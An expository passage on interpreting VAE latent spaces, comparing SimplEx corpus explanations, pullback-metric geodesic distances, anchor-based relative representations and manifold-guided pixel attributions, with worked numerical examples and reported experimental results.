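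There is some evidence that people can use dictionary entries without words. In the StylEx study, people reliably recognised a coordinate from its animations without having to name it.

Pictures are harder to use in large numbers. Olah and colleagues warn that even the hundreds of detectors in one layer can overwhelm a reader. To reduce the number, they put the activations for one image in a table, with a row for each position and a column for each detector, and approximate it by the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. This yields a few groups of detectors that tend to act together, along with a map of where each group is active. But each image needs its own groups, so someone who compared the attributions for two patients in this way would be comparing credit given to different groups. An analyst using words can instead add up the credit for "floppy ear" over a thousand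 images.

### Explaining a case by other cases

A doctor may find a risk model easier to understand through patients she already knows. Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, introduced SimplEx for this purpose. The user chooses a corpus of $C$ known cases, whose latent vectors are $z^{(1)}, \ldots, z^{(C)}$. SimplEx then approximates the latent vector $z$ of a new case by a mixture of them:

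$$\min_{w} \Big\lVert z - \sum_{c=1}^{C} w_c\, z^{(c)} \Big\rVert \quad \text{with } w_c \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_c w_c = 1$$

The corpus residual is the distance between a new patient's latent vector and the nearest mixture of known patients' vectors. Suppose three known patients have the latent vectors (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). A new patient at (1, 0.5) is a mixture of 25% of the first, 50% of the second and 25% of the third, so the residual is zero. A patient at (2, 2) lies outside the triangle formed by the three known patients. The nearest mixture is (1, 1), and from the residual of 1.41 the doctor can tell that these three patients cannot account for the new one.

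SimplEx requires the output to be a linear function of the latent vector so that the same weights also explain the output. If $h(z) = z_1 + z_2$, the known patients have outputs of 0, 2 and 2, and their weighted average is 1.5, which is the output for the patient at (1, 0.5). Rotating the latent space can shift credit between coordinates, but it doesn't change the weights on the known patients. A nonlinear change of coordinates can still alter those weights.

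Crabbé and colleagues tested SimplEx on a model of prostate cancer mortality, using data on 240,486 American patients. Mixtures of about five patients from a corpus of 100 reproduced both the latent vectors and the outputs almost perfectly. For handwritten digits, about five examples from a corpus of 1,000 were also enough. Averaging the nearest neighbours was less accurate, especially when the average included many neighbours.

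They then ranked 100 American and 100 British patients by their residuals against an American corpus. This separated the British patients more reliably than the other methods they tried, but not perfectly, because some American patients resembled the British ones. A hospital could use the residual to flag patients for whom a model is extrapolating.

But the choice of corpus can change the conclusion. For one misclassified British patient, the American corpus gave a mixture of very similar patients, all of whom the model had classified correctly, so the prediction looked safe. When the British corpus was used instead, the model had misclassified the patient weighted most heavily in the mixture.

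SimplEx also estimates which measurements of each known case matter. It applies the idea of integrated gradients to the encoder $E$. For measurement $i$ of case $c$ and a baseline input $x'$, it computes

$$\big(x_i^{(c)} - x'_i\big) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial E\big(x' + \alpha(x^{(c)} - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

which is the shift in latent space that the measurement produces between the baseline and the case. Comparing this with the new case's total shift from the baseline gives the measurement a share of the explanation. To check the shares, the team blacked out the most important pixels in the corpus images. This damaged the mixtures more than blacking out pixels chosen by ordinary integrated gradients, but only when they removed few pixels.

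The mixture need not be unique. If four known patients sit at the corners of a square in latent space, either diagonal pair explains a patient at the centre equally well, and a doctor who saw only one pair might draw the wrong conclusion. Even a unique mixture shows which patients are similar, but not what they have in common. The shares help more with a patient's record, where the measurements have names such as age and tumour stage, than with pixels. The experiments concern predictors, and Crabbé and colleagues leave autoencoders to future work.

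### Distances along the decoder's surface

As $z$ varies, the decoder's output traces a surface in the space of possible data. Equivalent models with the same surface must give the same distances along it, even if their coordinates differ. Syrota and colleagues made this idea precise.

Let $J(z)$ be the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each coordinate. A small latent step $dz$ moves the output by $J(z)\,dz$, and the squared length of that movement is

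$$dz^\top G(z)\, dz, \qquad \text{where } G(z) = J(z)^\top J(z)$$

The matrix $G$ is the pullback metric. It gives each latent step the length that the step has after decoding. The geodesic distance between latent vectors $a$ and $b$ is the length of the shortest path $\gamma$ between them by this measure:

$$d(a, b) = \min_{\gamma} \int_0^1 \sqrt{\dot\gamma(t)^\top G(\gamma(t))\, \dot\gamma(t)}\; dt$$

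Suppose a decoder maps a coordinate $z$ between 0 and 1 onto a half circle of radius 1, so that equal steps in $z$ give evenly spaced points. An equivalent model uses a stretched coordinate $u$, with $z = u(1+u)/2$ and a prior adjusted to match. The latent distance from the start of the half circle to its top is 0.5 in the first model and 0.62 in the second. The geodesic distance, measured along the half circle, is 1.57 in both.

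The general proof is similar. An indeterminacy transformation carries each latent path in one model to a path in the other that decodes to the same curve. The two paths therefore have the same length, and so do the shortest ones. Angles and volumes are safe for the same reason. The theorem has four conditions:

1. The latent space is closed and bounded, like the range of numbers a computer can store.
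2. Different latent vectors decode to different outputs.
3. Every small latent step changes the output, so $J$ has full column rank.
4. All the decoders under comparison have the same surface.

VAEs do not necessarily satisfy the second condition, because an ordinary neural network can map two different latent vectors to the same output. A collapsed coordinate violates both the second and third conditions.

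Geodesic distances also take a lot of computation, since each one requires a search for the shortest path. Syrota and colleagues prove that straight-line distances in latent space can be safe only if the decoder's surface is flat, in the sense that a rolled-up sheet of paper is still flat. *Enforcing Latent Euclidean Geometry in Single-Cell VAEs for Manifold Interpolation* (2025) therefore trains models of gene expression towards a flat geometry. Their decoders output probability distributions over gene counts, so the length of a latent step depends on how much it changes the distribution. Straight-line distances are also nearly safe in the models of yes-or-no data that Cui and Xu studied, at least when there are many measurements, because then little more than a rotation is left undetermined.

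### Thirty retrained models

Syrota and colleagues tested the theorem in practice by training 30 models with different random seeds. In every model, they measured the distance between the two images in each of the same 100 test pairs. They calculated each pair's variation by dividing the standard deviation of its distance across models by the mean, so distances of 9, 10 and 11 would give a variation of 0.1.

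They did this for two kinds of model. One had two coordinates, was trained on three kinds of handwritten digit and satisfied all four conditions. The other was an ordinary VAE with 64 coordinates, trained on photographs of celebrities, and its decoder might violate the second condition. Geodesic distances varied less than straight-line ones in both cases, with $t$-statistics of −8.64 for the digits and −22.33 for the faces. The published $p$-values are 1.00 because the null hypothesis in these tests was that geodesic distances vary less. With the hypotheses reversed, the $p$-values would be close to zero.

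This is strong evidence that the distances are more stable, even for a VAE outside the theorem's scope. However, the $t$-statistics do not measure how large the improvement is, and the variation appears only in histograms. The images along the geodesic and straight paths between two faces looked almost the same, so the benefit was limited to the distances.

### A stable distance can be the wrong one

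The theorem holds for any fixed way of measuring distance between data points, so distances can be the same across models without being useful. Syrota and colleagues give an extreme example in which any two different points are at distance 1. These distances would be the same in every model but uninformative.

For images, distance is usually measured by comparing pixels. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) points out that the pullback metric inherits the faults of whatever measure it starts from. Moving a sharp edge slightly can change many pixels without a viewer noticing, while a small lesion changes only a few. Comparing the internal features of an ordinary classifier is not a safe replacement, because tiny adversarial changes to an image can alter those features greatly. Syrota and colleagues reply that most data come with units, which makes it easier to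 choose a suitable measure. That is persuasive for a spectrum, but a patient's record may list age in years and blood pressure in millimetres of mercury, and someone has to decide how much weight to give each.

The problem is worse for diffusion models, which Syrota and colleagues list among those that satisfy their conditions. The noise such a model starts from has as many numbers as the image, so the decoder's "surface" fills the whole space of images. *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (Karczewski, Heinonen and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the decoder is deterministic, the shortest path always decodes to a straight line between the two images, which is a cross-fade. The geodesic distance is then the ordinary distance between the images, which can be computed without a model. The same reasoning applies to normalising flows that have as many latent coordinates as measurements.

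Karczewski and colleagues propose another distance between images, based on how much noise one must add to the first and then remove to reach the second. On 200 pairs of photographs, this distance had almost no correlation (−0.07) with a standard estimate of how different two images look to people. It may still be useful for other purposes, such as finding paths between the shapes of a molecule.

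### Similarity to fixed anchors

A cheaper method appeared before the theorem. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, choose a fixed set of data items as anchors and encode them as $a_1, \ldots, a_m$. They then replace each latent vector by its similarities to the anchors:

$$r(z) = \big(\cos(z, a_1), \ldots, \cos(z, a_m)\big)$$

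A rotation of the latent space moves $z$ and the anchors together. In the earlier example, a 45-degree rotation turned (2, 0) into (1.41, 1.41). The same rotation turns an anchor at (1, 1) into (0, 1.41), and the cosine between $z$ and the anchor is 0.71 before and after.

The method assumes that retraining preserves angles. Moschella and colleagues observed this in their experiments but did not prove it, and neural decoders allow changes that would violate it. To test the idea, they connected the encoder from one training run to the decoder from another, with no further training. These are the average squared errors for VAEs on four image datasets:

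| Input to the decoder | Encoder from the same run | Encoder from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Latent vector | 2.84 | 91.27 |
| Similarities to anchors | 5.22 | 14.97 |

The similarities made the two runs largely compatible, although the error was almost three times as high as with a matching encoder. Both models must also encode the same items, or matched ones such as a review and its translation. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes directly comparing independently trained spaces as "notoriously challenging" without such a correspondence.

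Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, combine anchors with the pullback metric. They replace cosine similarity with the length of the decoded path from $z$ to each anchor. To save computation, they use the straight latent path instead of searching for the shortest one. In tests on two image datasets, both kinds of path ranked pairs of images almost identically. With only a few anchors, they matched 10,000 test images between two separately trained autoencoders almost perfectly. However, straight paths no longer guarantee that the lengths agree exactly between latent spaces, because a path that is straight in one space may be curved in another.

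Results for larger image-recognition networks were mixed. On ImageNet, the version of the method that matched images best raised the matching score from 0.22 to 0.57, where 1 means the right image always ranks first. But when Yu and colleagues used the same version to pass one network's output to a classifier trained on another's, average accuracy was 47.9%, compared with 54.9% for cosines.

Each number in these lists measures similarity to a known item, so it has a meaning that $z_7$ lacks. An attribution could include "similarity to patient 12 contributed +0.8", and a doctor could look up patient 12. But if there are more anchors than latent coordinates, the cosines are redundant, and a linear predictor can give the same output with many different sets of weights. The contribution attributed to patient 12 would then depend on which set training produced.

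### Credit on the pixels

Another option is to assign credit to the input pixels, whose positions in the image are already known. Integrated gradients can do this, but its straight path from a blank image to a photograph passes through unrealistic faded images, which can add noise to the attributions. A VAE can supply a more realistic path.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) use the geodesic between the two images' latent vectors in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*. Equivalent models have the same geodesics after decoding, so the pixel credits don't depend on the latent coordinates. They report that their maps of the important pixels were clearer and harder to manipulate through small changes to the image.

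Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, also try to avoid regions where the classifier's output changes erratically. Their method, MA-GIG, works as follows:

1. Encode the baseline and the photograph, and start at the baseline's latent vector.
2. Decode the current vector and compute the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to each latent coordinate.
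3. Select the coordinates with the smallest gradients, typically 5% to 20% of them, and move these towards their values for the photograph.
4. Repeat, then decode the whole path.
5. For each pixel, multiply its gradient by its change at every step and add up the results.

The team scored the credits by revealing pixels in order of importance and recording the classifier's confidence, then subtracting its confidence when they removed pixels in the same order. MA-GIG scored highest of eight methods in eight of nine combinations of dataset and classifier. With one classifier on ImageNet, it scored 0.27, against 0.14 for ordinary integrated gradients and 0.15 for the geodesic method. The geodesic method did worse than the ordinary one in the other eight combinations, so a path that does not depend on the coordinates was no advantage by this measure.

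MA-GIG's path does depend on the latent coordinates. If the latent gradient is (1, 0), the method moves the second coordinate first. After a 45-degree rotation the gradient is (0.71, 0.71), and neither coordinate has priority. The pixel credits can therefore change with an arbitrary rotation of the latent space, even though no latent coordinate appears in the explanation. The choice of VAE also matters, and of the four compared on ImageNet, the one with the most accurate reconstructions gave the worst attributions.

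Pixel credits show where to look. In a heart trace, that may be what a cardiologist needs, since she can inspect the part of the wave that received the credit. Olah and colleagues doubt that pixels are the right unit for photographs, because the meaning of a pixel depends heavily on the pixels around it and even a change in brightness alters it. A highlighted ear could have mattered for its shape, colour or length, and a dictionary entry would have supplied that information.

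### Alike in what respect?

Syrota and colleagues justify their focus on distances by saying that domain experts "rarely assign meaning to the coordinates of latent variables". They base this on their own experience, without a survey. The claim is plausible for many tasks, such as grouping cells or finding related proteins, which a biologist can do with distances alone. Syrota and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which geodesic distances recovered evolutionary relationships between proteins that straight-line distances had missed.

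But experts may also leave coordinates unnamed because the names would be unreliable, and some do name them when they can check the names, as with the gene programmes, the decoded heartbeats and the lead titanate film. These researchers wanted to know what had changed, which can't be determined from a distance alone. For example, an untreated monocyte could be at distance 3 from both a monocyte treated with interferon and an untreated B cell, even though the first pair differs in its response to a drug and the second in cell type.

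As a possible compromise, Syrota and colleagues suggest looking for principal geodesics, the curves on the decoder's surface along which the data vary most, instead of meaningful coordinates. These curves come from the geometry that equivalent models share, so a dictionary of them might survive retraining better than a dictionary of coordinates. People would still have to name the curves and test the names, and a curve with high variation could mix several factors, as principal components often do. Syrota and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach does not readily apply to many causal questions. These questions often require separate, independent variables, and a geometry without preferred axes offers no obvious way to divide the latent space into them.
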